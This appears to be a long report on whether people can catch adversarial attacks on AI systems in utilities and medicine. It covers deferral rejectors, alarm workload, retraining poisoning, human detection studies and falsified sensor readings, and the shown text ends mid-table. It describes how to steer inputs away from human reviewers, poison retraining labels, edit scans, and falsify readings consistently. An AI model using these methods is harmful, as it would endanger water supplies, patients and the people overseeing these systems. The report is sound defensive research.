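In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. An input can be ambiguous, which tends to lower the model's confidence, or it can be unlike anything in the training data. The model may be wrong with high confidence about the second kind, so an anomaly trigger measures how unusual the input is rather than how confident the model is.

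To build one, engineers collect inputs they believe are clean and fit a description of normal conditions, such as the usual relation between river flow, temperature and turbidity. The trigger gives each new input a score that rises with its distance from that description. The engineers choose a threshold using clean inputs they set aside earlier. If 0.2% of those inputs score above the threshold, the trigger should have a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, as long as future conditions resemble those in the sample. A plant that collected its sample in a dry summer will get many more alarms in a wet autumn.

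An operator can add such a trigger in front of an existing model without access to the model's inner workings, which is convenient for a utility that bought its model from a vendor. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate trigger can't use information about where the model makes mistakes. It will flag unusual inputs that the model handles well and pass ordinary-looking ones that the model gets wrong.

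Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of unusual inputs, including gaps in the training data, broken sensors, gradual change in conditions and deliberate attacks. All of these can produce the same alert, so the validator has to find out which one caused it, usually with a cross-check. Most of the time, the cause will be a dirty probe or an unusual day.

Researchers disagree about how well anomaly scores hold up against an attacker. Miller and colleagues argue that the scores have been underrated, because a stronger attack changes the input more, which can make it easier to detect, and because an attacker who knows the classifier may not know the detector. They also report that a detector trained on examples of known attacks did badly when the attacker used a different method, which is a reason to train on normal inputs instead. But Erba and colleagues got most of an attack past a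 detector on the Singapore water data by altering only a few sensors. An operator shouldn't assume that the detector will stay secret, and the Singapore result more closely resembles conditions at a working plant.

### Learned deferral and how to attack it

The triggers above refer an input when it or the model's answer looks doubtful, regardless of whether a person would do better. In *learning to defer*, engineers train a separate model, the *rejector*, to choose between the AI and one or more people. A foggy image might go to a guard who knows the site, while the AI keeps the images that the guard couldn't interpret either.

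Engineers train the rejector on past cases for which they have the AI's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer. In each case, they score the AI by its error, and the person by their error plus a penalty for the time they take. The rejector learns to predict from the input which score will be lower. In the *two-stage* version, the AI model is already trained and only the rejector learns, so an operator can add the rejector to an existing system. The method needs records of people's decisions on a broad range of inputs, including easy ones that are not normally sent to a person. Ordinary records contain few or no attacks, so the rejector has little chance to learn whether people handle them better than the AI does.

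The rejector is also a model, and an attacker can fool it. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack alters the input slightly so that it goes to anyone but the best decision-maker. A targeted attack sends it to a decision-maker the attacker chooses, such as the weakest expert or a partner who earns a fee for each case. In a utility, an attacker could use the same method to keep a tampered image away from the validator, or to send the validator so many clean images that the tampered one waits in a queue.

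Montreuil and colleagues also propose a defence called SARD, which trains the rejector to keep its choice stable when the input changes by up to a fixed amount. The table compares SARD with ordinary two-stage systems under the untargeted attack.

| Task and measure | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | SARD, clean | SARD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy (%) | 72.8 | 17.2 | 67.0 | 49.8 |
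| House prices, average error (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Object detection, precision score | 44.4 | 9.7 | 43.9 | 39.0 |

When the attack on image classification targeted the weakest expert, accuracy fell to 13.4% in the ordinary system and 64.8% with SARD. On clean inputs, SARD lowered accuracy by nearly six points in image classification but very little in the other two tasks.

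SARD comes with a mathematical guarantee about training. Minimising the true cost of wrong referrals under attack is too hard to compute, so the method minimises a smoother substitute. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true cost exceeds the best achievable one by at most

ε₀ + *k*ε₁.

Here ε₀ is how far the AI model's error is from its best achievable value, ε₁ is how far the rejector's training fell short on the substitute, and *k* is a constant that depends on the form of the substitute. If training goes well, referral under attack is close to the best any rejector could do. The proof doesn't certify the decision on any single input, and the best achievable result may still be poor.

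The guarantee also covers only changes up to the fixed size, and the analysis assumes that the attack doesn't alter the experts' answers. A false turbidity reading breaks both conditions, because the change is large and the person who relies on it will be wrong too. The experiments used software in place of human experts. In the classification task, the experts were simulations that gave the right answer 94% of the time in their own categories, and in the other tasks they were neural networks. The results therefore show that an unprotected rejector is a serious weakness, but they don't show how well SARD would protect a control room.

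An operator can reduce this risk more simply by choosing some cases for human review in a way that doesn't depend on the input the attacker controls. One way is to review a random sample, because altering an image doesn't change its chance of selection. Another is to refer every command to close a large valve, or every mismatch between a turbidity meter and a second meter on its own cable.

### Workload when attacks are rare

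Suppose a utility's AI system processes 10,000 inputs a day and receives one adversarial input a month. If the trigger catches 95% of attacks and has a 4% false alarm rate, as in the road-sign experiment, it would raise about 400 false alerts a day, or 12,000 in a 30-day month. It would catch an average of 0.95 attacks in that month, so the validator would see one real attack in about 12,600 alerts.

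In general, the share of alerts that are real is

*b* × *C* / (*b* × *C* + (1 − *b*) × *F*),

where *b* is the base rate, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate. The base rate here is 1 in 300,000. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would barely change the result, but halving the false alarm rate would nearly double the share of real alerts.

If the utility has time for 20 reviews a day, the false alarm rate must fall to 0.2%. The table shows the rates in between, assuming each review takes two minutes and the catch rate stays at 95%.

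| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Review time a day | Alerts for each attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 13 hours 20 minutes | 12,600 |
| 2% | 200 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6,300 |
| 1% | 100 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3,200 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 40 minutes | 630 |

In practice, raising the threshold for an alert also lowers the catch rate, as Song and colleagues found when they varied the share of copies that had to agree. In their tests on small photographs, the strictest agreement rule produced false alarms on more than 20% of clean images. Requiring only 60% of the copies to agree cut this to between 5% and 10%, but an attack then had to make more of the copies disagree before a person looked.

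The right threshold depends on the harm an attack can do. Suppose that cutting the false alarm rate from 4% to 0.2% also cuts the catch rate from 95% to 50%. The utility saves 380 reviews a day, or about 139,000 a year, but misses 5.4 more attacks a year. It therefore avoids roughly 26,000 reviews, or 860 hours of work, for each additional attack it misses. Those 860 hours are worth spending if a successful attack could leave a town without safe water, but not if it would cause a wrong entry in a maintenance log. This calculation holds only if people examine the four-hundredth alert of the day as carefully as the twentieth, which is doubtful.

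### What control rooms can handle

Process industries have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their standards bodies have published limits. The best known limits are in ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises them as a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console, with about two rated suboptimal and more than two rated poor. In *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, Hollifield gives the daily equivalents: roughly 150 alarms is likely to be acceptable, and roughly 300 is the most an operator can manage. Hollifield sits on the ISA-18 committee and works for a company that sells alarm management services.

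The 400 false alerts a day in the example come to 2.8 every ten minutes, which is in the poor range even without ordinary process alarms. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, operators at an Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms when they received 300 to 400 a day. In September 1998, explosions there killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators also found other problems, so the case doesn't show that 400 alerts a day lead to disaster, but it does show that operators can come to ignore alarms at about that rate.

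An operator should count a console's existing alarms before adding a trigger. Twenty more alerts a day would be manageable at a quiet console, but would push the total over the target at one that already receives 150.

These limits are a rough guide, not a measured threshold. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. IChemE Safety Centre explains that the ten-minute figure allows an operator time to assess a situation, correct it and see the process recover. Labelling a picture takes a few seconds, so a validator who does nothing else could handle more pictures than the limits suggest. A validator could handle far fewer if each cross-check involves a walk to the river, which takes longer than ten minutes. The IChemE summary uses the third edition of EEMUA's guide, and EEMUA issued a fourth in December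 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

A low daily average can include short periods with more alarms than an operator can handle. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, comfortably within the target, but included bursts of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. An operator who can handle at most ten alarms in ten minutes would have missed about 182 of the alarms in those two bursts. Triggers for adversarial inputs will probably produce similar bursts, because a storm or a dirty lens makes many inputs unusual at once. A budget of 20 reviews a day therefore needs a rule for days when 300 inputs are flagged, and an attacker may well choose to act on such a day.

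According to Hollifield, just 10 to 30 individual alarms commonly produce 60% to 80% of all alarm activations on a system. Many of these alarms switch on and off repeatedly around a limit, which short delays and wider margins usually fix. A utility can reduce false alerts from its trigger in a similar way by sorting them by camera or sensor, repairing the worst devices, and combining a run of alerts from one sensor into a single case. Switching off the alerts from a troublesome camera also reduces the workload, but it leaves a gap that an attacker could find.

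Another way to reach 0.2% is to put a second automatic check between the trigger and the validator. Suppose the 400 false alerts a day go first to a comparison with a separate sensor, and 5% of them fail it too. The validator then receives 20 false alerts a day. If the comparison catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the two checks together catch about 90%, while the stricter threshold in the earlier calculation caught only 50% for the same workload. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If fog confuses both the camera and the second camera next to it, most of the false alerts will still reach the validator.

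### Retraining the trigger on reviewed cases

The validator labels each reviewed input as clean, faulty or adversarial. Engineers can then add these cases to the training data, retrain the trigger and set a new threshold. Twenty reviews a day provide about 7,300 labels a year, but in the running example no more than 12 of them would be attacks. Nearly all the new training cases would be non-attacks, such as harmless fog and dirty lenses, so retraining is more likely to reduce false alarms than to raise the catch rate.

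Wrong labels on attacks also do more harm because there are so few attacks. If the validator mistakes 4 of 12 attacks for clean inputs, a third of the attack examples train the trigger to let attacks through. Mislabeling a clean input does much less harm because thousands of others outweigh it. A second opinion is most useful for cases that the validator cleared without a cross-check, at least where the original alert was strong.

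An attacker can corrupt the labels on purpose. Miller and colleagues describe early research on spam filters in which the attacker sent ordinary-looking mail from a blacklisted address. The system labelled the mail as spam because of the address and retrained on it, which made the filter worse at recognising legitimate mail. An automatic rule assigned those labels, but people can make the same mistake if they judge an input by its source instead of examining it. An attacker might also send odd but harmless inputs, which a validator would rightly mark as clean, until the retrained trigger stops flagging similar inputs.

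Miller and colleagues discuss a safeguard that tests whether new training data lowers accuracy on examples known to be free of poisoning. A utility could keep a locked set of old inputs, including some simulated attacks, with labels that staff have confirmed by laboratory test or site visit. It could then reject any new version of the trigger that does worse on this set. The method fails if the attacker reached the records before the utility set the examples aside.

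Reviewed cases are also a biased sample, because people see only what the old trigger flagged. An attack it missed never gets a label, so retraining can't correct the error. Reserving two of the twenty daily reviews for random inputs would help a little. Two in 10,000 is far too few to catch an attack that happens once a month, but over a year the engineers would get about 730 labels, mostly for inputs that raised no alarm. That would be enough to reveal an ordinary fault that affects one input in a hundred.

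## Can people see the manipulations that fool a model?

In an essay on military AI for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks argues that human performance is "strongly robust" to attacks on AI. Attackers have made a classifier report a rifle where a person sees a turtle, and tape on a stop sign can mislead a self-driving car but only annoys a human driver. He therefore recommends keeping people involved in the decisions of such systems. He supports his claim about human performance with examples of attacks on AI, not with tests of people.

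Tests of people give mixed results, partly because the claim that people can see these manipulations combines two abilities. A person may fail to notice that an attacker has altered a photograph of a turtle (input inspection) and still know that it shows a turtle (output check). People are generally better at recognizing the turtle than at noticing the alteration. Neither ability helps much if the attacker removes the turtle from the photograph.

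### Noise, patches and filters

Researchers often say that people can't see their attacks, but they rarely test this. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 published attacks on six image collections, including road signs, house numbers and everyday photographs. Computer science students at three institutions then made 30,369 judgements of the results in 1,526 questionnaires.

The students worked under three conditions, each representing a different kind of inspector. Some saw each altered image beside its clean original and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The rest judged single images without examples.

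The attacks also differ in what they change. Noise alters many pixels slightly. A patch is a small, conspicuous addition, such as a black and white square. Whole-image changes include colour filters, faint overlays and slight warping. Some noise attacks target a normally trained model, while others are the trigger for a backdoor. The table gives the catch rates, as ranges where Liu and colleagues report only a range.

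| | Beside the original | With three clean examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise against a normal model | 62% | 49% | 54–61% |
| Noise as a backdoor pattern | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Patches | 93% | 89% | 89–92% |
| Whole-image changes | 73% | About 50% | 54% |
| All attacks | 76% | 62% | 68% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 5% | 12% | 24% |

The side-by-side figures apply mainly to the review of training data, where the owner may still have the originals. A control room has no clean copy of the camera images it receives. The lack of an original matters most when an attack changes the whole image. Students caught an Instagram-style photo filter 99% of the time beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it, because a picture with odd colours still looks like an ordinary picture. The hardest attack to spot in single images was a slight elastic warp, which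 students caught 18% of the time with examples and 33% without.

Students without examples caught more attacks than students with examples, but only because they were more willing to call any image suspicious. Students with examples flagged altered images five times as often as clean ones, compared with three times as often for students without examples. An operator could therefore help validators by showing them a few clean images from the same camera, preferably in different weather and light.

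False alarms also depended heavily on the type of image. Students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean everyday photographs in every condition, but without examples they flagged 49% of clean images of digits on busy coloured backgrounds. A sharp daytime view of a substation is closer to the photographs, but a grainy night view may be closer to the digits.

Liu and colleagues first tried the side-by-side test on online workers, paid 50 cents a questionnaire, and included some identical pairs and some pairs of completely different pictures. The workers called about half of each kind different, as if they had answered at random. The students' catch rates therefore depend on people actually looking at the pictures, which took the students only three to five seconds per question.

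The size of the change matters as much as its type. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people recruited online ten photographs of birds, each in a clean version and four noisy ones, for a total of 50 images per person. The noise changed each colour value by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps, depending on the version, on a scale from 0 to 255.

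The table compares the human results with the accuracy of two versions of the same image classifier on attacked bird photographs. One version had ordinary training, and the other had *adversarial training*, in which engineers include attacked images in the training data. On clean photographs, the first version was right 74% of the time and the second 53%.

| Largest change to a colour value | People who notice | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
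|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 0.15% | 44% |
| 4 | More than half | 0% | 21% |
| 8 | More than 80% | 0% | 6% |

Noise that people almost always miss already makes the ordinary model nearly useless, so an attacker has no reason to use noise they can see. To fool the adversarially trained model reliably, the attacker must make changes large enough for most people to notice, assuming that noise aimed at this model looks much like the noise in the survey. But adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on clean images, which is a serious drawback, at least on this task.

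The 80% figure is probably close to the best people can do. Participants saw samples of the noise beforehand, and each picture appeared in five versions, so they could compare a noisy bird with a cleaner one from earlier in the survey. The students in Liu and colleagues' study had neither advantage and caught only about half of the noise attacks, most of which had a limit of 8.

### Why invisible noise can still fail

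People can check a model's output without seeing the noise that fooled it. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out that if an AI reports cancer on a scan that still looks as healthy as it did before the attack, a radiologist may easily catch the error.

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) tested this kind of output check. They added faint noise to photographs from 20 categories, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 77% to 8%. They then showed each altered photograph and the classifier's label to five online workers and asked whether the label was relevant to the image. The workers agreed with 22% of the labels, a catch rate of roughly 78%.

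Some of the labels that workers accepted were understandable. In one case, the attack had made the classifier call a jeep with a red cross on it an ambulance. The question was also lenient, since a label can be relevant without being the best description. A guard deciding whether a picture shows a person or an animal has a clearer task. However, Stock and Cisse's attack succeeded if the model gave any wrong label. An attacker who can steer the model towards a plausible error, such as mistaking one type of vehicle for another, would be harder to catch.

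In a second round of the same experiment, Stock and Cisse showed workers only the parts of each photograph that had most influenced the classifier's answer. The workers' agreement with the labels rose from 22% to 31%. Stock and Cisse regard this as an advantage, because the explanation makes the AI's mistake easier to understand. For a security check it is a drawback, because the workers no longer saw the parts of the picture that contradicted the label. An operator can add this kind of explanation to a validator's screen but shouldn't replace the full image with it.

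Some systems don't keep the full image. Danks concedes in his IEEE Spectrum essay that a sensor with its own AI may pass on only what it flags as unusual and discard the evidence a person would need to recognise an attack. He also accepts that people who have the evidence may not have time to look at it. His examples come from military surveillance, but a utility that installs cameras with built-in AI to save bandwidth could face the same problem. The utility would need to store the images at least until the validator has finished with them.

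Some output checks need an expert. Anyone can say whether a picture shows a person at a fence, but few people could check the output of a classifier that sorts birds into 200 species, as the one in Redgrave and Czajka's experiments did. Judging whether a photograph of an insulator shows a harmless stain or a crack also takes expertise, so a utility would need an experienced line engineer for that check.

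*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static, and suggested that people might help to defend against such attacks. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of answers on offer. When the researchers controlled for such factors in five further experiments, agreement fell to near chance. A validator therefore needs to see the AI's answer and shouldn't have to guess it.

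### Altered mammograms

An output check fails when the attacker changes the content that both the AI and the person rely on. If someone adds a convincing tumour to a healthy scan, the AI reports cancer and the radiologist sees it too, so the AI's answer fits the image. Without a cross-check, the radiologist can catch the attack only by noticing that the image has been altered.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether specialists can spot manipulated mammograms. They trained three models on 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had breast cancer. One model detected cancer, another inserted cancerous tissue into healthy images, and the third removed it from images that showed cancer.

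The cancer detector correctly classified 363 of the 438 test images before they were altered. After the alterations, it gave the opposite answer for 251 of those 363 (69.1%). Removing a cancer fooled the detector much more often than adding one. It missed 42 of the 44 cancers (95.5%) it had found in the original images, and it reported cancer in 209 of the 319 healthy images (65.5%) to which the attack had added one. Removal is also more dangerous for the patient, because a missed cancer may not be followed up, whereas a false positive normally leads to further tests.

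Five radiologists who specialised in breast imaging then judged whether images were real. They could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure", and they didn't make a diagnosis. They worked through five sessions:

1. They looked at 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
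4. They studied 100 sets of images for training. Each set showed a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two.
5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

The table compares the sessions before and after training. The last two columns give the share of real images that the radiologist did not accept as real. These shares are close to false alarm rates, but they also count the occasional "unsure" answer.

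| Years of experience | Altered images caught, before | Altered images caught, after | Real images not accepted, before | Real images not accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

Before training, the radiologists caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images, but these rates are misleading without the false alarm rates. The radiologist with less than a year of experience caught 44% of the altered images but also rejected 39% of the real ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The radiologist with 12 years of experience caught 35% but accepted every real image, so a warning from that radiologist would have been worth acting on.

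Training clearly helped only the radiologist with 12 years of experience, who caught many more altered images while raising few false alarms. The one with 13 years also caught more, but became more suspicious of all images and by the end rejected half of the real ones. The most experienced radiologist did not improve and raised more false alarms, and the least experienced did worse than before. Only one of the five had a higher share of correct answers overall after the training.

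Zhou and colleagues judge the training more favourably. They argue that it helped the more experienced radiologists to spot fakes, and that hospitals can tolerate extra false alarms because a missed attack does more harm than a second look at a real image. That is reasonable if attacks are common, but a clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year can't recheck half of them to find one fake. The training was also very basic: the radiologists studied the pictures alone, and nobody explained what to look for. A better course might work, but this one gives no reason to expect that showing staff examples will be enough.

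Neither seniority nor time spent on the images predicted success. The radiologist with 7 years of experience did best, and the two who spent the most time were less accurate than the other three.

If the altered images that fool the detector are as hard for people to spot as the others, the detector and a radiologist together would miss 20 of every 100 altered images with the best radiologist before training, and 49 with the worst. Both figures depend on the radiologist examining every scan for tampering, which isn't part of a normal reading.

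In some respects, the experiment was harder than hospital work, because the radiologists saw single images at roughly half the original width and height, without the patient's history. Zhou and colleagues note that in practice, earlier scans and clinical notes can alert a radiologist when an attacker has replaced the whole image with a newly generated one. These records might also reveal that a tumour has vanished since the last visit. They are less useful when the attack adds a small new tumour, because screening is meant to find new tumours.

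In other respects, the experiment was easier, because the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes and the fakes date from 2021. When two of the radiologists also judged altered images at a lower resolution, they were more accurate overall and needed less time. Zhou and colleagues expect better generators to produce sharper fakes, which are harder to identify. The participants didn't make diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show how often an altered scan leads a radiologist to a wrong one.

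The result applies fairly well to other images that an attacker can edit, such as inspection photographs of a dam or a pipeline. An inspector who can recognize a crack may not be able to tell that a photograph has been edited. The exact percentages don't apply to other images, because they depend on the generator, the type of image and the five individuals involved.

### Fake web pages

Unlike altered scans, phishing pages have to deceive a person as well as an automatic detector. A change that gets a page past the detector is useless to the attacker if the victim notices something is wrong. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* whether the changes that fool a detector also make a page look more suspicious.

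The researchers built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then got phishing pages past it by adding small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible as the user types it, or changing the background. They also used 28 real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector.

Each of 470 participants in the United States rated screenshots of 15 pages, one for each of 15 well-known brands. Half of the participants saw eight ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw eight adversarial pages that had passed a detector. The remaining seven pages were legitimate in both groups.

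| Type of page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 51% |
| All adversarial pages | 62% |
| With typing errors | 85% |
| With added images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Real pages that passed a commercial detector | 63% |

Participants recognised adversarial pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, but only because of the pages with typing errors and the real adversarial pages. For the other three alterations, Yuan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from ordinary phishing, so an attacker could use them to get past the detector without making victims more suspicious. Participants also mistook 12% to 14% of the legitimate pages for phishing.

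Yuan and colleagues also looked at the reasons participants gave. Of the comments they could classify, 74% of those on pages with typing errors mentioned the errors, but only 4% of those on pages with a new background mentioned the background, although it was the larger visual change. People who caught the attack on these pages usually gave other reasons, for example that the company wouldn't normally ask for a login at that point. They judged whether the page made sense and didn't notice what had fooled the detector.

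Participants were slightly less accurate on pages of brands whose sites they said they visited sometimes or often. Yuan and colleagues suspect overconfidence. If familiarity with a site has the same effect at work, an employee who logs in to a supplier's portal every day may not be the best judge of a copy of it. Participants who already knew about phishing did about four percentage points better overall.

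The findings are relevant to utilities because phishing is a common way into their office networks, but the participants acted as potential victims, not as validators. A security analyst who reviews a suspect page can look up its address and read its code. The results also show that people notice errors in a page's wording more readily than changes in its decoration. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to find a planted instruction in a contractor's report, but a careful attacker can write the instruction without mistakes and in the report's style.

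### Can the same noise mislead the person?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether noise that misleads a model can also mislead a person. They designed noise to fool ten models at once, after adapting the models to mimic how the human eye blurs the edges of a scene. The noise was visible, changing pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

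People made more mistakes when the noise pushed a picture of a cat towards "dog" than when they saw the clean picture. To rule out that the noise merely made the picture harder to see, the researchers also showed pictures with the same noise upside down. The flipped noise misled people less often. In another test, neither of the two answers on offer was right. For example, when a picture of an aeroplane carried noise for "dog", people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than chance. The noise evidently contains features that people associate with dogs.

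The effect on accuracy was modest. In an experiment of the same design, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*) found that the noise raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same noise turned upside down. Elsayed and colleagues say that people without a time limit could generally still tell what the pictures showed. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the limit for 50 people who had to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the noise and 8.9% with the upside-down noise. They caution that noise this strong may simply hide important parts of the picture.

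To avoid that problem, Veerabadran and colleagues ran three more experiments, each with about 390 people, and used much fainter noise. Participants looked at two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In some trials the picture showed something else, such as an omelette. People tended to choose the version that a neural network would choose. When no pixel changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, they did so in 52% of trials in one of the experiments, where chance is 50%. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to design the noise chose that version in 85% of trials.

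These experiments forced people to choose between answers when nothing in the picture favored either one. When participants only had to name what a picture showed, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps. Danks's claim is therefore well supported for clear pictures and noise of this kind. Such noise is unlikely to mislead a validator who looks at a clear image for several seconds.

A validator who only glances at each image is more exposed, although even a hurried person looks for much longer than 63 milliseconds. A slight bias might also be more likely when objects are blurred or distant, but the experiments didn't test this at a real workplace. As a precaution, an operator can let validators keep an image on the screen, enlarge it and answer "can't tell". The "can't tell" option avoids the forced choice that most of these effects depend on.

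### What the participants expected

Nearly all of these catch rates come from people who were looking for manipulation and saw a lot of it. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test, nine out of ten pairs contained an altered image. Four out of five of Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs were noisy, about half of the phishing study's pages were fake, and so were half the mammograms in the main sessions. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what users can do. A validator in a control room may go months without seeing an attack, and will probably catch a smaller share.

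People who expect fakes can also raise more false alarms. In the second mammogram session, every image was real, but the radiologists didn't know that. Three of the five accepted no more than 60% of the images as real. When altered images appeared in the next session, four of the five became significantly better at recognising the real ones, and one of those four went from accepting 60% to 94%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned from the fakes what to look for. A validator who is told that images may be fake but never sees an example may therefore raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they withheld clean examples from their students.

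None of the participants worked in a control room. Students and online workers can reasonably stand in for a guard who looks at pictures of a fence, since that task needs no special knowledge. But they are a poor substitute for an engineer who reads thermal images of transformers, and the radiologists are a closer match.

### What a guard at a substation could catch

The table applies the results above to four ways an attacker could try to get a person past the camera at a substation fence. In each case, the AI system sends the picture and its own answer to a guard. None of these studies tested this task, so the entries are estimates, and they assume an attentive guard and a clear picture.

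| What the attacker does | Can the guard see the tampering? | Can the guard see that the AI is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Adds faint noise to the video | Rarely | Usually |
| Wears a printed pattern that confuses the model | Usually | Usually |
| Shifts the colours or warps the picture | About half the time | Usually, if the person is still recognisable |
| Edits the person out of the picture | Sometimes | No, because the answer fits the edited picture |

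In the first three cases, the intruder is still visible, so the guard's best chance is to look at what the whole picture shows rather than search it for signs of tampering. This also makes the job easier to staff, since a guard can recognise a person climbing a fence without knowing about adversarial noise.

When the attacker edits the person out, the AI is right about the picture it received, and the guard will probably agree that the fence is empty. A second camera on a separate connection, a motion sensor, or a walk to the fence could reveal the intruder. Falsified sensor readings, such as the low turbidity value at the water plant, create the same difficulty, and a single number gives the validator even less to inspect than an edited photograph.

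## Do operators notice when their own readings are false?

When an attacker falsifies a sensor reading, the operator and the AI system usually receive the same false number, so checking the AI's output against that reading won't reveal the falsification. The operator can still notice that the readings contradict one another or something the attacker doesn't control.

### A tank that empties behind a steady display

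Suppose a tank with a floor area of 50 square metres supplies a town with water. An AI system reads the level, the inflow and the outflow, and decides when to start a second pump. The three readings depend on one another, because any water that enters the tank and doesn't leave must raise the level:

Δ*h* = (*Q*(in) − *Q*(out)) × *t* / *A*.

Here Δ*h* is the change in water level, *Q*(in) and *Q*(out) are the inflow and outflow, *t* is the elapsed time, and *A* is the tank's floor area. Tonight 60 cubic metres an hour flow in and 100 flow out, so the level falls by 0.8 metres an hour. The attacker wants the tank to run dry and hides the fall in one of two ways.

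| | True state | Display, false level | Display, three false readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow (cubic metres an hour) | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Outflow (cubic metres an hour) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Level at the start (metres) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Level after one hour (metres) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Change that the flows imply (metres) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Do the readings balance? | Yes | No | Yes |

If the attacker falsifies only the level reading, the AI's decision to leave the second pump off looks right because the reported level is 3.0 metres. But an operator who subtracts the outflow from the inflow finds that 40 cubic metres of water are unaccounted for. At least one reading must be wrong, but the operator can't tell which from this calculation, and a broken meter could cause the same mismatch. Software can run this check on every cycle.

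If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the balance can be off by 3.2 cubic metres an hour without any attack. An attacker who stays within that margin can hide a fall of about 1.5 metres in the tank's water level in a day, but that is slow enough for someone who looks at the tank daily to catch.

If the attacker falsifies all three readings consistently, operators can't detect the attack by comparing them. The display shows a balanced tank while the real one empties in three hours and 45 minutes. To find out, someone has to look at a gauge on the side of the tank, read a meter at the pumping station upstream, or take a call from a customer who has no water. The attacker could also leave the outflow reading alone and falsify only the inflow and tank level, raising the displayed inflow to 100, so one accurate reading doesn't protect operators if the false ones agree with it.

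### False readings that behave like real ones

The same reasoning applies to readings that change over time. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, studied attackers who feed an AI controller false readings that follow the system's normal behaviour from one moment to the next. They measure how conspicuous an attack is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

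*P*(*x*) is the probability that the controller sees a sequence *x* of readings when there is no attack, *Q*(*x*) is its probability during an attack, and the sum covers all possible sequences. If the divergence is zero, someone who has only the readings can do no better than guess whether an attack is under way. The attacker looks for the most harmful attack that keeps the divergence below a chosen limit.

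Franzmeyer and colleagues give an abstract example that can be applied to the river at a water plant. Suppose the river is muddy on one day in three, at random. If an attacker always reported the opposite of the truth, the records would show mud on two days in three, a divergence of 0.23 for each day's reading, and staff would eventually notice. A more careful attacker reports clear water on every muddy day and mud on half of the clear days. Half of the clear days is one-third of all days, so the records still show mud on one day in three and the divergence is zero, although the reading is false on two days in three. Staff could not detect this attack from years of the meter's data, but they could detect it on the first muddy day by looking at a jar of river water.

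Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether people notice attacks. Ten graduate students watched short clips of two simple simulated systems, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a moving cart. After seeing each system without an attack, they judged whether the system in each further clip was the same. The table gives the share of clips they judged to be different. SA-MDP and MNP are older attacks that are not designed to follow the system's normal behaviour.

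| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
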